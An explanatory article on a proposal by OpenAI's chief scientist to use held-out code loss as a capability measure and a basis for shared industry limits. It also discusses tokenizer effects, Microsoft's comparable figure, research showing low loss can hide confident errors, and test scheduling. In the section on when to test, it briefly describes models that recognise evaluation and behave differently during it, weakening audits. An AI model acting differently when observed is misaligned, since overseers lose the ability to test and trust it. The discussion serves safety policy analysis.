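The flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may partly reflect a change of tokenizer. OpenAI switched from cl100k, which it used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer tokens, so the total penalty is divided by a smaller number and the loss per token goes up. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a newer model that scored 0.91 would be as good as one that scored 0.86 with the old tokenizer, and the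 chart would not show the improvement.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi, which links to his post, calls this unlikely but possible, partly because OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. Small samples make averages noisy, but the noise matters less here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same text, and a file that is unusually hard for one model is probably hard for the others too. A bias would be more serious. For example, if code resembling the sample got into recent models' training data, their losses would fall for a reason unrelated to ability.

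The unknown floor on the loss makes predictions about future models more uncertain than the tokenizer or the sample does, since those matter most for comparing the older models with each other. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. The floor also determines how much more compute is needed to reach the next range. The floors in the table below are invented, and the loss above each floor shrinks with compute at the rate the refitted Chinchilla formula implies when a developer divides compute well between model size and data.

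| Assumed floor | Removable loss at 0.76 | Removable loss at 0.70 | Extra compute needed to get from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 | About 4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | About 14 times |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.05 | About 80 times |

The Chinchilla exponents come from different text, so these figures are only rough illustrations. Better training methods would also reduce the compute required. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing the compute behind each point on its chart.

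### Microsoft's figure

Microsoft was the first company after OpenAI to report a loss. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman announced that MAI-2 Base, Microsoft's own pretrained model, had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which OpenAI had allowed Microsoft to use. He placed it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He considers the numbers directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, and he committed Microsoft to reporting its progress on a common held-out test. PYMNTS summarises his view as that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, which is true of developers with different tokenizers and is why he suggested bits per byte. If the tokens in OpenAI's code averaged four bytes, 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte (0.819 divided by four, then by ln 2 to convert to base 2). The conversion corrects for differences in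 tokenizers but not in training data. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its codebase, they have an advantage over Microsoft's on this test.

Comparing the two base models would test Pachocki's claim, since different teams built them and their losses are nearly equal. If equal loss means equal latent ability, the same post-training should bring them to about the same level on hard problems in mathematics and security.

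### Confident and wrong

PYMNTS also reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy. This probably refers to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026). They posted it in February, nine months before Pachocki's essay, so it is not a reply to him.

Their main result concerns a simple task, copying a string of 0s and 1s with a transformer. They prove that if a common type of model can confidently copy one string at any length, it must copy some other long strings wrongly, with a loss close to its loss on the first. Suppose a model has to copy 999 zeros followed by a single 1, and it gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.001. It will output a zero at the end, so the copy is wrong. But the large penalty on the last token is averaged over a thousand tokens, so the average loss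 is only 0.008.

Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small transformer they trained to copy strings, and less clearly in Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two strings got closer.

They also show that a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Consider a test made up of yes-or-no questions. A model that gets a share *a* of them right, and always gives its answer a probability of *c*, has a loss of

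loss = −a·ln c − (1 − a)·ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.70, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6. Picking the model with the lower loss would mean picking the less accurate one. In experiments on another task, such misleading comparisons arose mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

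Neither result contradicts a general link between loss and ability across OpenAI's models, whose losses fell on a varied sample of code. But they show that a model with a low average loss can still fail completely on particular inputs. A low average can also obscure a rare skill that the model has newly mastered.

### When to test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to repeating its tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that adjusts for improvements in training methods. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from finetuning and tools. A developer following such a rule has to ensure that a model can't change too much between tests, but doesn't need to know which ability will appear at which scale.

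Whether fourfold is a short enough interval depends on how much a model can change within it. With the floors assumed above, fourfold more compute would take a model from a loss of 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.74. A developer would need between one and just over three intervals to reach Pachocki's next range. If several abilities appear together, as OpenAI's account of mathematics and cybersecurity suggests they may, a model could change a lot within one interval.

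Developers could instead repeat the tests whenever loss falls by a set amount. This would account for better algorithms, and tests could begin partway through a training run. But more frequent tests don't help if a model behaves differently during them, and Pachocki predicts that models will increasingly recognise when someone is testing or training them. He also expects current methods of auditing a model's behaviour to work less well.

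A schedule based on loss would also have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this gap with tests every three months, and a developer that schedules tests by loss would need a similar rule to cover post-training. Neither schedule determines what to test for. If nobody has named the next abilities, developers also need to explore each new model without a fixed list of tests before relying on it, even internally.

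### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can monitor and understand AI systems better. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared standards for evaluating such models and for challenging the developer's case that they are safe. He wants these standards to be ready by the time anyone first uses the models.

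*OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown* (Kahn, 2026) links the timing to industry alarm over a report on AI speeding up AI research. Pachocki thinks AI could improve pretraining methods faster than it improves monitoring. Barak, who now works at OpenAI, summarises the danger as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss produce more clever ideas.

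A limit on compute alone might fail because a developer could stay under it and still build a much stronger model if new methods reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, therefore considers loss a better basis for limits than compute, though not necessarily the right one. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls loss a natural metric for limits under many possible agreements.

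Another advantage of loss is that developers can forecast it. A company planning a large training run could use smaller runs to estimate whether the model would cross an agreed limit, and postpone the large run before spending the money. It could also monitor the loss during training and stop early. Limits based on dangerous abilities are harder to apply in advance, because an ability may appear only in the finished model.

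The first argument against a limit on loss is that it would not cover post-training. A company could keep its base models' loss just above the limit and continue to make them more capable through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as OpenAI did for nearly three years with little change in loss. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include a second limit that covers this, but he does not propose one.

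O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss does not measure what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. He would instead base limits on tests of task completion, respect for access permissions and safe behaviour in isolated environments. His objection is sound, but these tests cover only known risks, and Pachocki's reason for using loss is that such tests may miss new abilities. A sensible agreement would therefore need both loss limits and behavioural tests.

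A limit would also change companies' incentives, since they now want the lowest loss they can get. Under a limit, a company could keep its measured loss high by training on less text of the kind used in the test, while improving in other areas. Several varied test sets would make this harder. The sets would have to stay secret to keep them out of training data, but someone would still have to run them on every company's models.

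PYMNTS notes that the essay sets no first limit and no date. Reuters found that the essay also does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. Altman endorsed common limits and suggested discussing loss as part of the safety standards that leading developers had agreed to establish under a White House accord.

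By 30 November, Microsoft had supported OpenAI's disclosure and published its own figure, but Anthropic had not published one. The newsletter thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and others to do so, arguing that even scores that can't be compared between companies would show how fast each company's models were improving. Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of specific capabilities, though the newsletter complains that it has not named a concrete alternative. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason not to publish, since it had recently sold shares to the public and securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December.
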